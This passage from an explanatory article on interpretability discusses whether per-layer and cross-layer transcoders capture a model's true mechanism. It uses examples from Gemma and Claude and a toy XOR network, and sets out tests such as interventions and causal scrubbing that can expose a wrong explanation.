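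A more specific comparison uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features, and in it the prediction looked like pure memorisation from the words of the licence. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features affect the output, so the cross-layer graph seems to have missed something. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding steps the model does not take.

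In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the lookup table and the original network give different answers. In this reader's view, a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Such an input is easy to find for a hand-made version of the table in which the feature for "*a* and *c* true, *b* and *d* false" is ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) and the features for the other three combinations are similar. This table agrees with the network on all 16 training inputs, but not on *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1. In the network, one first-layer neuron has the value 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the others are 0, so the answer is 2 − 1 = 1. In the table, the largest sum inside a ReLU is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so the answer is 0.

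The researchers replied that two mechanisms can also agree on every input. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another digit by digit, and their answers would never differ. Another reader suggested that a one-layer transcoder could be faithful in this task, since one layer is enough to compute the function. The researchers disagreed because the original network takes two steps, and the transcoder is meant to show how that network reaches the answer.

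They also proposed fixing this by penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately. The penalty for writing to two layers would then be 2 instead of 1.41, the same as for two features. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. This is one person's informal result, but it suggests that the lower penalty for using one feature across several layers may not be the main reason for the concentration in early layers.

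### Tests that can expose a wrong mechanism

Both toy transcoders reproduced their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, so requiring closer agreement with the model's outputs on the training distribution would not have exposed the wrong mechanism in either. Testing on held-out examples from the same distribution would not help much either. Graph completeness and the replacement score have the same weakness, because a transcoder that makes no errors gets perfect scores however it computes its outputs.

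New inputs can expose a wrong mechanism if they separate features that always occur together in the training data. In the invented example, (1, 1, 0) works because it activates two of the three coordinates in *p* without the third. The swapped dictionary for Gemma 2 9B worked the same way. But constructing such an input requires some idea of what the model might be doing instead, and a graph with hundreds of nodes leaves many possibilities. Comparing small changes, as Olah does, requires less guesswork because it can reveal a difference even at a familiar input such as *p*.

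If two mechanisms agree on all inputs, only intervening on the intermediate steps can distinguish them. In the XOR network, setting the first-layer results to zero just before they reach the second layer changes the answer from 1 to 0 when both pairs differ. The cross-layer graph predicts no change, because it has no link from those results to the answer. Causal scrubbing could test the same step by swapping intermediate values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

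The intervention has to be made in the original model, and the effect has to be one that the method does not guarantee. Lindsey and colleagues therefore place the most weight on changes in the model's output. But Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed both in the graph and during interventions, so the prediction and the test will both miss the effect of a feature that mainly redirects attention.

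Predicting a particular wrong answer is a harder test than predicting that the right answer will become less likely. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the separate routes, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.
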